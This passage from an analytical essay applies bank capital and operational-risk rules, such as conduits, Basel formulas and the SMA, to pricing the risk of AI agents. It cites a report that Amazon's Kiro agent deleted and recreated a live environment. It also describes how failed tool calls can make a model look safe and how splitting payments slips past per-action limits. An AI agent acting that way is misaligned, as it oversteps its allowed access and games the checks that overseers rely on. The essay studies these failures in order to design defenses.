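Multiplying the three averages gives about $650, a sixth of the true $3,956. The company can avoid this underestimate by calculating expected harm separately for ordinary and attacked episodes. It can also multiply the share of harmful episodes by the average total cost of a harmful episode, which gives the right answer regardless of how the factors are correlated. But that average has to include attacks, and a short record may contain none.

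Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes of 12 steps each, with attacks in 3% of them. In an attacked episode, the chance of a harmful financial action rose from 0.4% to 18% per step, the recoverable share of the harm fell from 85% to 25%, and the agent's reach grew 2.5 times. The expected loss was $1,775 per episode, 2.1 times the $838 they got by multiplying the separate averages. Attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. The 99.9th-percentile loss was about $373,000, or 210 times the expected loss.

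These parameters are illustrative rather than measured, so neither the 2.1 nor the 98% is an estimate for any real agent. The direction of the error is more believable, because it requires only that attacks tend to worsen the factors together. A company that tests its agent without attackers could measure ordinary episodes very accurately and still miss most of the expected loss.

Testing single episodes also misses part of the risk. When Nagaraj and Lee made attacks more likely to hit many episodes at once, none of their limits on a single episode failed, although the combined losses of many agents would have become much worse. Every limit failed when they moderately worsened all the factors together. A company therefore needs separate estimates of how bad an attacked episode is and how many episodes an attack would hit.

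### The argument that agents have no analogue of capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no analogue of the capital that banks hold against a bad year. Their argument has three premises:

1. Capital and bank losses are both in money, but the harms that agents cause have no common unit.
2. A dollar of capital covers any kind of loss, but an agent's safeguards are not interchangeable.
3. Capital can make good a loss afterwards, but some harm can't be made good.

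They conclude that a company must choose the right safeguards in advance and must prevent irreversible harm because no reserve can absorb it.

The first premise is too strong, because courts and insurers put prices on data leaks. Courts approve settlements for people whose data has leaked, and Leung and colleagues count eight products that publicly offer cover for the disclosure of sensitive information. But these prices reflect only what a company has to pay, which doesn't include all the harm to the patient.

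Nagaraj and Lee are right that fixing an exchange rate between a leaked record and a dollar "hides a value judgement inside a constant", but their limits contain value judgments too. In their worked solution, allowing one more unit of data exposure would save 0.48 units of spending on safeguards, and allowing one more unit of compliance breaches would save 0.30. A company that thinks both limits are exactly right has in effect put a price on each kind of harm, though using limits may let its board agree on those prices without naming a figure.

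The second premise is correct but proves less than it seems to. A backup can't recall an email, and a reviewer can't restore a deleted database. Adding more of the same safeguard also helps less and less. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, each added unit of review lowered the 99% loss by about $4,100 at first, but by only about $600 once there was already a lot of review. But banks' safeguards aren't interchangeable either, since a locked vault doesn't stop a rogue trader, and banks still hold capital. So the company has to choose safeguards for each kind of harm, but it can still hold money to cover misdirected payments.

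The third premise is the strongest, although it covers fewer cases than Nagaraj and Lee suggest. Their examples are a stolen dataset, a payment that nobody can recall, and a destructive action on a live system. The company can't recall the payment, but it can undo the harm to the intended supplier by paying them from its own money. Capital also lets the company pay what it owes after a data theft, but payment doesn't fully repair some harms. A patient whose diagnosis is stolen may receive $500 in compensation, but the people who read the diagnosis still know it.

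Nagaraj and Lee also offer a proof that prevention is sometimes the only safeguard that works. In their example, an irreversible catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.6% of episodes, so the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes is at least about $30,000. If the company's limit for that average is $2,500, no amount of review or backup can bring it down to the limit.

The proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action. The paper acknowledges this assumption, which is often false. For example, a person who has to approve a payment before it is sent can stop it. If the reviewer catches 90% of catastrophes, the minimum falls to about $3,000, which is still above the limit. At 95%, it falls to about $1,500, and the proof no longer rules out review. The result does apply to safeguards that act only after the damage, such as an alarm that goes off once the data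 has left.

### A limit alongside the charge

Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting the average loss in the worst cases for each kind of harm, and separately limiting the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. A company that wants a productivity figure can keep the probability limit and use a charge for everything else. It first rules out any setup that exceeds the limit, then picks the one with the highest risk-adjusted output from the rest.

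Suppose a chain of clinics has 200,000 patients and wants an agent to answer their questions. The agent could have access only to the record of the patient it is helping, or to all records at once. Full access would let it spot patterns across patients. A leak of all the records would cost the clinics $50 per patient, or $10 million. The clinics estimate that, with full access, the chance of such a leak is one in 500 a year, even if a person approves large exports.

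| | All records | One record at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Savings after running and review costs | $2.70 million | $1.50 million |
| Chance of leaking all records in a year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected loss from such a leak | $20,000 | $100 |
| Tail charge at 10% | $998,000 | none |
| Risk-adjusted output | $1.68 million | $1.50 million |
| Passes a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year | no | yes |

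The clinics would choose full access if they considered only the charge, but the limit means they have to choose access to one record at a time, at a cost of about $182,000 a year.

The clinics can check whether the limit is reasonable by calculating the price it implies. The limit prevents about 0.002 leaks a year, so it costs roughly $91 million per leak prevented, or about $460 per patient. It is worth having if a leak would do the average patient at least that much harm beyond the $50 the clinics would pay. That seems plausible for psychiatric records and unlikely for appointment times. The clinics could also add the $460 to the charge and reach the same decision. A limit is more useful when people can agree that an event must be extremely rare but can't agree on a price for it.

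A limit on the chance of irreversible harm should apply to a year of work and to all of a company's agents together. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a 0.066% chance of an irreversible catastrophe remained in each session after review, which is within a limit of 0.1% per session. At a million sessions a year, that agent would cause about 660 catastrophes. If ten agents with separate databases each have a one in 10,000 chance of a leak, the company's chance of at least one leak could be as high as one in 1,000. If the agents all share one flaw, that chance stays near one in 10,000, but all ten databases could leak at once.

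Nobody can confirm such a small probability from experience. By the rule of three, the clinics would need about 30,000 years without a leak to show that the yearly chance is below one in 10,000. They can, however, check the agent's permissions. If its login can open only one record, and the agent can't change that rule, a leak of all the records would require a separate failure in the access system. The one in 100,000 is still an estimate, but it now depends almost entirely on ordinary software that the clinics can inspect, rather than on how the agent behaves.

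## Keeping risk from being moved outside the measure

A manager charged for risk can reduce it or move it somewhere the charge doesn't apply. Moving it is often cheaper. If the clinics in the last example let an outside vendor's agent search all their records, their own agent would stay within its limit, but the patients would be no safer. Banks moved more than a trillion dollars of assets this way before 2008, so their experience shows what a charge on agents has to prevent.

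### How banks moved loans off their books

A bank with $100 million of ordinary corporate loans had to hold about $8 million of capital against them. An *asset-backed commercial paper conduit* let it take much the same risk with far less capital:

1. The bank sets up a separate company, the conduit, whose only purpose is to hold financial assets.
2. The conduit buys loans and securities that typically run for three to five years. Some come from the bank itself.
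3. To pay for them, the conduit sells commercial paper, a form of debt that it usually repays within 30 days. The buyers are mostly money market funds.
4. When the paper comes due, the conduit sells new paper and uses the proceeds to repay the old.
5. The bank guarantees that it will repay investors if the conduit can't sell new paper. In return it takes a fee or the conduit's profits.

The capital requirement depended on the wording of the guarantee. Under a *credit guarantee*, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the loans, so regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the loans itself. Under a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank had to pay only if the loans were not in default, so in theory investors bore the risk of bad loans.

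In practice the investors bore hardly any of the risk. The contracts defined default by measures that change slowly, such as credit ratings or the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Investors who saw trouble coming could stop buying new paper, and the bank would have to repay them before the loans were officially in default.

For $100 million of loans, the requirements were roughly:

| Treatment | Share of the loans that counted | Capital |
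|---|---|---|
| On the bank's books, or with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8 million |
| Liquidity guarantee, US until 2004 | 0% | none |
| Liquidity guarantee, US from 2004 | 10% | $0.8 million |
| Liquidity guarantee, Europe under the newer Basel II rules | 20% | $1.6 million |

The energy company Enron had hidden debt in off-balance-sheet vehicles before it collapsed in 2001. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) then began to require US banks to put similar vehicles, called conduits, on their balance sheets. This nearly ended the use of conduits to avoid capital requirements, but in July 2004, bank regulators permanently allowed banks to leave these assets out of their main capital calculation.

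US banks also had to pass a simpler test, which compared capital with total assets. They could keep a conduit out of that test by selling its expected loss to someone else. According to one estimate, the notes that banks sold for this purpose came to only 0.1% of conduit assets, or $10 million for a $10 billion conduit. If the assets then lost 5% of their value, the buyers of the notes would lose $10 million and the bank up to $490 million. The sale therefore left the bank exposed to rare, large losses. A company that subtracts only the expected loss from its agent's output makes a similar mistake.

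### Who bore the losses

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) tested whether conduits passed any risk to investors. It combined credit-rating reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009 with banks' accounts and records of nearly 780,000 sales of conduit paper in the US. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of it, and liquidity guarantees covered 61%.

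On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, the amount of conduit paper had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

During the run, paper with weaker guarantees shrank by about half compared with paper that had liquidity guarantees. Paper with credit guarantees held up about as well as paper with liquidity guarantees, so investors evidently saw little difference between the two, although regulators treated them very differently.

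They were right. By the end of 2008, no conduit with either kind of guarantee had defaulted, and investors had received full repayment on 97.5% of all conduit paper. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost at most about $5 billion. The totals are rough because they depend on an assumed loss of 5% to 15% in the value of conduit assets. The split between sponsors and investors is more reliable because it comes mostly from the record of which conduits repaid.

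The evidence that banks did this to save capital is also fairly strong. Banks with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. Credit guarantees, which saved no capital, had no clear link to bank equity, although banks used them so rarely that a real link would have been hard to detect. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduits as for loans on the books, and banks there sponsored none.

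Conduits earned banks about 0.1% of assets a year. A full charge would have required banks to hold 8% capital against those assets. At an extra cost of 5%, that capital would have cost 0.4% of assets, so each conduit would have lost money. The charge would not have covered the worst losses, but it would probably have stopped banks from setting up most conduits. The German bank Sachsen Landesbank had guaranteed $12.5 billion of conduit paper with $1.3 billion of capital, and it needed a bailout eight days after the run began.

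### What the repairs closed

In 2009 FASB dropped the calculation that had given banks a reason to sell the expected loss. A bank now has to include a vehicle in its accounts if it directs the vehicle's most important activities and could bear significant losses or gain significant benefits from it. US regulators ended their 2004 exemption in January 2010.

The Basel Committee raised the *credit conversion factor*, the share of a commitment that counts as if the bank had already lent the money. For short-term liquidity guarantees to vehicles like conduits, the factor rose from 20% to 50% in 2009 and later to 100%. At 100%, guaranteeing a loan requires as much capital as holding one with the same risk weight, so the wording of the guarantee no longer affects how much capital the bank needs.

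Risk weights can still be too low, as they were for many mortgage securities before 2008. The Basel *leverage ratio* therefore doesn't use them. It requires core capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, including its commitments. A $100 million guarantee that counts in full requires $3 million of capital, however safe the loans look. But when the leverage ratio requires more capital than the risk-weighted rule, a bank can take more risk without having to hold more capital.

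*Risk retention* rules address nearly the opposite problem, in which a lender sells all the risk in its loans and so has little reason to check its borrowers. US and EU rules generally require whoever packages loans for sale to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. Such a rule wouldn't have stopped the conduits, because the banks behind them had kept nearly all of the risk.

The last gap is support that no contract requires. During the financial crisis, some banks rescued funds and financial vehicles because letting them fail would have hurt the banks' reputations. The Basel Committee's *Final guidelines on identification and management of step-in risk* (2017) call the risk of providing such support *step-in risk*. Banks have to list the entities they might rescue, estimate the cost and report the result to their supervisor. The guidelines impose no automatic capital charge, which seems reasonable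 for something so hard to predict but leaves a lot to the bank's own judgment.

The current version of the guidelines, the Basel Committee's *Step-in risk* (2026), limits when a bank can leave an entity out. A contract under which the bank won't help is not enough, and only an enforceable law forbidding help excludes a whole class of entities. A bank may ignore entities too small to matter, but it must first add up similar ones, since trouble at one can spread to the rest.

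### Smaller evasions in loss data

A bank can also make its operational risk look smaller one loss at a time. The Basel Committee's current rule, *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), covers four ways of doing this.

A bank might record an operational loss as a credit loss. Suppose an employee forgets to register the collateral for a loan, the borrower defaults, and the bank loses €3 million that the collateral would have covered. The bank may leave this loss out of its operational data only if its capital calculation for credit risk already includes it. An invoice company needs a similar rule. Otherwise, its finance team could record a payment to a fake supplier as a bad debt, and the loss wouldn't be counted against the agent.

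A bank might also keep an event below the €20,000 reporting threshold by recording its cost in pieces. The rule therefore adds up all the costs of one event. If an error costs €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next, the bank has to report the total of €23,000. But the sum covers only the last ten years, which can exclude a large loss. In an example from the Basel Committee, an event cost a bank €1 million in 2010 and €300,000 in 2013, and the bank recovered €500,000 in 2015. Once 2010 is more than ten years back, the event appears as a gain of €200,000, and the bank leaves it out.

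A third way is to drop the losses of a business that the bank has closed or sold. This requires the supervisor's approval, which should be rare, and the bank must show that the cause of the loss couldn't recur elsewhere in its operations. It must also publish its losses with and without these exclusions. A bank that buys a business must add ten years of that business's losses to its own.

For agents, a retired model is the equivalent of a closed business. The company shouldn't count the old model's mistakes toward the new model's error rate, except as a starting guess. But if the old model deleted a database because its login had full permissions, and the new model uses the same login, the cause remains, so the company should keep that loss in its estimate of how large losses can be.

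Finally, a bank might claim credit for insurance that never pays. Banks that used their own models could once reduce their capital requirement by up to 20% for holding insurance. Under the current rule, insurance counts only after the insurer has paid, like any other recovery. The rule doesn't count premiums as losses. A productivity figure should include them in running costs, because otherwise an insured agent would look better than it is.

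### How agent losses leave the accounts

The simplest way for a company to move an agent's losses onto its customers is by contract. Suppose the invoice company sells its agent as a service to 1,000 small businesses and limits its liability to $500 per error. If the agent makes 20 harmful payments a year, costing $25,000 each on average, the losses total $500,000, of which the company pays at most $10,000. Its accounts then leave out at least $490,000 of the harm.

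$10,000 may be too low even for measuring the company's own profit. If a faulty update misdirects payments at 300 customers in one morning, the company may have to repay them in full to keep them, even if the contract doesn't require it. This is called step-in risk. Nobody expects the company to repay more than the contract requires after one bad payment, so the company should estimate this risk for the worst year.

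A company can also blame a person for an agent's error. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used, and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Standard. The agent had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment." Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI," and says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. In a second statement, about outages at its online store, Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools, and it attributes that incident to an engineering team's error as well.

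Both accounts of the Kiro outage could be true. Someone may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may then have used it badly. Nearly every agent loss involves a person who granted a permission or approved a step, so a company that records all of these as user error will report almost no agent losses, even when its agents contributed to them.

Blaming the approver is least fair when they had no real chance to catch the mistake. If one employee has to approve the invoice company's million payments in a working year of 2,000 hours, that leaves 7.2 seconds for each. A better rule is to count a loss against the agent whenever it proposed or carried out the harmful action, and to record the approval as a failed check. But if the employee told the agent to pay the wrong supplier and the agent obeyed, the error is the employee's.

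Outsourcing can improve the figures even more. Suppose again that 18 of the invoice company's 20 harmful payments occur among the 20,000 invoices on which a supplier has changed its bank details. The company pays an extra $2 per invoice to have a vendor's agent process these, but that agent makes just as many mistakes, so the payments are no safer. With a tail index of 1.25, the combined expected loss and tail charge for the company's own agent still falls from $1.83 million to about $0.26 million a year, and the company's risk-adjusted output rises from $0.17 million to about $1.7 million.

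The risk moves to the vendor only if the vendor can pay for the loss. If the vendor is worth $1 million and misdirects a payment of $5 million, the company will probably bear most of the loss. The Basel Committee tells banks to consider this for suppliers of critical services that they couldn't replace quickly. Risk can also go unmeasured when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, called a sub-agent. If the company counts only the first agent's actions, its figures will omit a harmful payment by the sub-agent.

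A test can also understate risk by leaving out the cases most likely to go wrong. In an earlier example, invoices with changed bank details made up 2% of live work and caused nearly all the errors. A company whose test left them out would expect one harmful payment a year, when the true number would be about 21. The omission may be unintentional, since unusual cases are harder to build into a test. But the company should state what share of its live work the test represents and assume a cautiously high error rate for the rest, much as banks have to show their losses before and after exclusions.

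Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds two less obvious ways to move risk outside the measure, one of which is failing to act. In a simulation of customer refunds, the software rejected about 36% of tool calls from the model Kimi-K2.5 as malformed before checking their risk. If each rejected call counts as a safe outcome, a model looks safer the more malformed calls it makes. Chen would charge a fee for each failed call and send the case to a person.

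In Chen's model, an operator gains from failed calls only if the charge for an action exceeds the action's value plus the cost of the failure. An operator in that position would do better to stop attempting the action. A misleading comparison between AI models is probably the more realistic danger, and a company can avoid it by dividing the number of harmful actions by the number of successful calls rather than by all attempts.

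The other route is to declare one model and use another. A company might get a low premium for a reliable model and then switch to a cheaper one. To deter this, the penalty has to be at least the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If the switch saves $50,000 and an audit would detect it one time in five, the penalty should be at least $250,000.

Some harm never reaches the company's accounts. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that criminals take over the invoice agent's email account and send fake bills to 200 other businesses. Each of those businesses would lose $5,000, and the company would spend $20,000 on repairs. The company's expected loss is $2,000 a year, while the other businesses' combined expected loss is $100,000. A control that prevents the takeover for $30,000 a year would save more than it costs overall, but the company would lose money by buying it. Similarly,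 in Nagaraj and Lee's model of firms whose agents can spread failures to one another, each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the harm can spread.

### Splitting one payment into many

When each payment has its own limit or price, an agent or a fraudster can break a large payment into small ones. If the bank blocks payments above $1 million, a fraudster who wants $3 million can send four invoices for $750,000 each. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the same weakness. Spending rules there usually check one transaction at a time, so a series of valid payments can add up to far more than the owner meant to allow.

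In the paper that introduced the toll, the charge for an action's extra risk, Chen proves that splitting saves nothing if the charge depends only on cumulative exposure. Here exposure could be the total that the agent has paid out so far. Let Φ(E) be the total charge for an exposure of E. An action that raises exposure from E₁ to E₂ then costs

> Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)

The charge for the next action is Φ(E₃) − Φ(E₂), and so on. The charges form a telescoping sum, in which each middle term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out. Only the last total minus the first remains, however many steps lie in between.

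Suppose Φ(E) is (E / $10,000)² dollars, so that the charge rises faster as exposure grows. A single payment of $100,000 costs $100. Splitting it gives these results:

| How the company pays $100,000 | Charge |
|---|---|
| One payment | $100 |
| Ten payments of $10,000, each priced as if it were the first | 10 × $1 = $10 |
| Ten payments of $10,000, priced on cumulative exposure | $1 + $3 + $5 + … + $19 = $100 |
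| $50,000 each through two legal entities with separate totals | $25 + $25 = $50 |
| $50,000 directly and $50,000 through another firm's agent that nobody charges | $25 |

The result holds only within what Chen calls an *underwriting boundary*, the set of activities that share one running total. A boundary might be one legal entity's payments in one currency over the past 30 days. The last two rows show how a second entity or a proxy agent gets around it. Opening a new session or relabeling payments as refunds also works if it starts a new total.

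The system also has to update the total before it prices the next action. If ten copies of an agent check the total at the same moment, each may read zero and pay $1. The risk also has to depend on the total and not on the order of the actions. This condition fails when an agent changes a supplier's bank details and then pays an invoice, because paying first would be much safer.

In the later paper, Chen closes the gap between entities by adding up the exposure of everything under common control and charging for the sum. In the example, the two entities together would again pay $100. A stricter version charges the larger of this amount and the sum of the separate charges, in case someone has set the combined charge too low.

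The proof is sound, but it assumes that the company can't hide a proxy or a related firm from whoever calculates the charge, which is the hard part to ensure. Inside one company, an auditor can probably check this from bank accounts and login records. An insurer that sees only what its customer reports may find it much harder.

### Where to draw the boundary

A reasonable test is whether someone can move work between two activities, or whether one failure could hit both. If either is true, the activities belong inside the same boundary. In practice, that suggests several rules:

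- Include sub-agents, subsidiaries and vendors' agents when they do work that the company would otherwise do itself.
- Decide by who directs the work and who would pay for a disaster, not by what the contract says.
- Use a rolling period. If the total returns to zero every midnight, ten payments on ten days cost $10 in the example instead of $100.
- Convert currencies and link similar actions, so that a refund and a payment to the same account add to the same total.
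- Add up small exclusions before calling them too small to matter.
- Have someone who doesn't benefit from an exclusion approve it, and report the results with and without it.
- Report harm to outsiders on its own line, because the company won't pay for most of it.

A boundary can also be too wide. Suppose two departments use unrelated agents and each pays out $100,000. With separate totals, they are charged $100 each, or $200 combined. With a shared total, the combined charge is $400. The higher charge is justified if both agents run on the same model and could fail together, but otherwise it penalizes the departments for a shared risk that doesn't exist. If a third department then adds a $1,000 payout to the shared total, its charge is $4.01 instead of one cent, an increase its manager can't control.

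A shared total also slows agents down. If each update takes a twentieth of a second and only one can run at a time, the agents together can make at most 20 payments a second. That is plenty for the invoice company, which averages about one every 30 seconds, but far too few for a large payment network. Such a network could give each agent a fixed allowance in advance and update the shared total only when an agent asks for more.

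If the invoice company and its vendor both count the same $5 million loss, each may have a sensible view of its own risk, but anyone who adds up losses across companies will count it twice. A researcher can correct for this using the record of who finally paid.

The most serious drawback of a wide boundary with a heavy charge may be that it drives work out of the measure. Banks set up conduits because they had to hold less capital against loans there than against loans on their own books. If the invoice company charges agents for risk but not people, a department can have its agent draft every payment and an employee paste the drafts into the bank's website unread. The payments would count as human work and escape the charge, though they would contain the same errors. The company should treat a payment that nobody really checked as the agent's own, and charge clerks' payments for risk in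 the same way.

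## Checking the charge against outcomes, simpler formulas and insurance prices

Even a company that draws the boundary well can get the charge wrong, because most of the charge may depend on a loss nobody has seen. For the invoice company with a tail index of 1.25 and no payment limit, $1.33 million of the $1.83 million charge comes from a yearly loss of $13.8 million, the worst expected in about 1,000 years.

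### Why waiting can't test the 99.9% loss

Suppose the company's estimate is badly wrong, and the true chance of losing more than $13.8 million in a year is one in 100. The company would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without such a loss, and its record would then look the same as if the estimate were right. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 years without such a loss to show that the yearly chance is below one in 1,000.

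If the loss does happen within ten years, the company has good reason to doubt its estimate, since the chance of this would be only 1% if the estimate were correct. By then, however, the company has already lost the money. Combining the records of 100 companies would give 1,000 years of data in a decade, but if they all use the same AI model, their bad years will tend to coincide and the data will be much less informative.

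### What a company can test

The number of errors is the easiest forecast to check. If the invoice company expects 20 harmful payments a year and the errors are independent, it should see between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years. If it sees 45, either the rate is wrong or many of the errors share a cause.

The company can also check how many losses exceed moderate amounts. Of the 60 losses in its three-year record, it should expect these numbers:

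| Losses above | Tail index 2 | Tail index 1.25 | Tail index 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| $50,000 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| $100,000 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

If 12 of the losses exceed $20,000, the company can reject a tail index of 2, but it can't tell an index of 1.25 from one of 1.1. With an index of 2, that many losses would exceed $20,000 less than once in 1,000 tries.

A fair test uses losses that played no part in the estimate. The company could use its first two years to forecast the third, or forecast each month from the months before it. A useful monthly forecast is the loss that one month in ten should exceed. If the forecasts are correct, there is about a 95% chance that losses will exceed them between one and seven times in 36 months. Twelve times would mean that losses are larger or more bunched than the company assumed. This test works within a few years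 because it concerns ordinary bad months, so it provides little evidence about the worst year in 1,000.

The company can also remove the largest loss and repeat the calculation. Suppose the largest of the 60 losses was $1 million. Without it, the estimated tail index rises from 1.25 to 1.38, and the 99.9% loss falls from $13.8 million to about $6.4 million. The agent's risk-adjusted output rises from $0.17 million to about $1 million a year, so one payment out of three million largely determines whether the agent looks worth having. The company should report both results rather than drop the loss, which may be its best evidence about the tail. With a $1 million limit on each payment, removing the loss would change the output by only about $0.1 million.

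Finally, the company can compare its model with scenarios. Suppose its fraud specialists think criminals could steal $20 million in one payment about once in 50 years. With a tail index of 1.25, the model predicts such a loss once in 1,600 years, so at least one estimate is badly wrong. The specialists are guessing too, but they can describe the theft step by step, and someone can check whether the agent's permissions allow each step. The company can check a $1 million limit even more easily, by trying to send slightly more from a test account. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, describe the same benefit at banks, where experts who discussed possible losses often found new ways to control them.

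### How banks lost the use of their own models

Banks had the same trouble with the 99.9% loss, and supervisors eventually stopped relying on banks' models of it. Basel II, the international rules of 2004, offered three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. The simplest was 15% of a bank's average gross income, and another applied different percentages to different business lines. The third, the advanced measurement approach, used a bank's own model, usually a loss distribution approach. US regulators required large banks to use the third.

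Ames and his coauthors knew these models well but weren't neutral. Two of them worked for the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, and the bank State Street supported the third. They report that in one US bank's data, different versions of the same standard distribution fitted the losses almost equally well but implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion.

The results also depended on how a bank classified its losses. It could count losses from rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, as internal fraud or as a bad business practice. A large loss might leave the capital requirement unchanged in one category but multiply it in another.

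With pooled data, penalties for rigging LIBOR could raise the capital requirement of a bank that had never helped set the rate. That bank would struggle to argue that the penalties were irrelevant, because the pool hid which bank had paid them and why. An agent loss pool that hid each agent's model and permissions would cause similar disputes.

Better safeguards did little to lower a bank's capital requirement. A bank that suffered a large loss would usually fix the weakness behind it, but the requirement calculated by its model would still rise because the loss was now in the data. Scenarios and reviews of the bank's controls could have reflected the improvement. Ames and colleagues report a widespread view in the industry that US regulators let these inputs raise capital but not lower it. The regulators were reasonably worried that banks would be tempted to write milder scenarios to cut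 their requirements.

In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed ending the advanced approach. It gave two main reasons: the approach was too complex, and banks modeled their risk so differently that nobody could compare the results. This had made capital requirements more variable and weakened confidence in banks' capital ratios. The Committee removed the models in its December 2017 reforms (Basel Committee, *Definitions and application*).

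Critics replied that the proposed formula had similar faults. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested it on hypothetical and realistic banks and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk, and that capital generally varied more across banks than under the old models. *Don't let the SMA kill op risk modelling* cites Peter Sands, a former chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, who complained that the formula gave banks few if any reasons to manage operational risk better.

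Before the proposal, Ames and colleagues had suggested a compromise in which regulators, who see every bank's losses, could set the shape of the tail and each bank would estimate the rest. For the invoice company, fixing the tail index at 1.25 would leave only the frequency of errors uncertain, and the 99.9% loss would lie between about $9 million and $20 million instead of between $2.6 million and $160 million. However, an error in the fixed value would affect everyone who uses it.

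According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks still planned to use the models for the additional capital that supervisors set bank by bank.

### The formula that replaced the models

The new requirement is a charge on a bank's size, multiplied by a number that reflects its past losses:

> capital = size charge × loss multiplier

The Basel Committee measures size with a *business indicator*, which adds up interest, fee and trading items from the bank's accounts and averages them over three years. The size charge is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion therefore has a size charge of

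> 12% × €1 billion + 15% × €9 billion = €1.47 billion

The multiplier uses the bank's average yearly loss over the past ten years:

> loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss / size charge)^0.8)

Here e is about 2.718. If 15 times the average loss equals the size charge, the multiplier is ln(e), which is exactly 1. For the €10 billion bank, the results are:

| Average yearly loss | Multiplier | Capital |
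|---|---|---|
| none | 0.54 | €0.80 billion |
| €49 million | 0.83 | €1.22 billion |
| €98 million | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €196 million | 1.24 | €1.82 billion |

Doubling the losses from €98 million to €196 million raises the capital requirement by only 24%. A single €1 billion loss adds €100 million to the ten-year average and about €0.36 billion to the requirement, then drops out after ten years. The formula is far steadier than a model that could give $500 million or $5 billion from the same data.

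The formula is steady partly because it ignores a lot about risk. A bank that loses €98 million every year to card fraud gets the same requirement as one that loses €980 million to a rogue trader once in ten years, although the second is much more likely to fail in a single bad year. A loss from nine years ago counts as much as one from last year, even if the bank has since fixed the cause. And if two banks with indicators of €1 billion each merge, their combined capital requirement rises from €240 million to €270 million before any change in the multiplier, even though the merger itself may not have increased risk.

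The rules also discourage poor record-keeping. A bank whose loss data fall short of the standard must hold at least the full size-based charge, so it can't use an incomplete record to get a multiplier below 1.

### Where the formula stands in 2026

National supervisors may set the multiplier to 1 for all their banks, so that past losses don't affect the requirement. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* shows that Australia ignores loss history, while Canada uses it. The EU, which has applied the formula since January 2025, also ignores loss history.

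The United States is close to doing the same. Its 2023 proposal would have let past losses raise a bank's requirement but not lower it. On March 19, 2026, regulators issued a new proposal without the multiplier, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The charge would depend only on business volume and would mostly apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Net income from investment management and some other services would count at a 70% discount, because these activities have caused fewer operational losses. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Fed to finalize the rules that month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

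Banks still think the US charge is too high. Four trade groups argue in a June 2026 letter that it overlaps with the Fed's stress tests, so banks would hold capital twice for the same operational risk (Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association, Financial Services Forum and Consumer Bankers Association, 2026).

With the multiplier at 1, the €10 billion bank needs €1.47 billion in capital whether it loses €49 million or €196 million a year. The EU has left loss data out of its main charge for operational risk after more than two decades of collecting them, and the US plans to leave them out too. The Basel standard still requires banks in such countries to publish their losses, so investors can at least judge the record themselves.

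### A fixed-rate charge for agents

An equivalent for agents would multiply the number of actions of each type by a fixed rate. An industry body or supervisor would set the rates, ideally from pooled losses. With invented rates, the invoice company's charge might be:

| Type of action | Actions a year | Rate | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to an account used before | 980,000 | $0.10 | $98,000 |
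| Payment to a supplier with changed bank details | 20,000 | $20 | $400,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | $498,000 |

I chose the rates so that the total is close to the $0.55 million that the company's own model gives with a tail index of 1.25 and a $1 million limit on each payment. Other types of action would need other measures of exposure. For access to personal data, the number of records the agent can access would be a better measure than the number it reads.

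With a flat rate per invoice, the company loses the ability to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. In the earlier example, a fast agent saves $2 million a year with 20 harmful payments, and a careful one saves $1.5 million with five. Without a payment limit and with a tail index of 1.25, the modeled charge puts the careful agent ahead by about $0.76 million. A flat rate of $1.83 per invoice puts the fast agent ahead by $0.5 million, because the charge is the same for both agents.

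A multiplier like the Basel one would help, but not enough. If 20 errors a year give a multiplier of 1, five errors give about 0.72. That lowers the careful agent's charge to $1.31 million and raises its output to about $0.19 million, barely above the fast agent's $0.17 million. A formula for agents should probably respond more strongly than this to the number of errors, which a company can measure fairly well within a year, and less to the size of the largest loss, which depends mostly on luck.

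In return, a flat rate is harder to manipulate. Under the modeled charge, leaving one $1 million loss out of the record raised the agent's output by about $0.9 million a year, which gives a manager a strong reason to blame that loss on someone else. Hiding the loss saves nothing under a flat rate. A manager could still save $19.90 per payment by labeling payments with changed bank details as ordinary, but an auditor can check this against the bank's records. The manager also has as much incentive as before to move work to a vendor.

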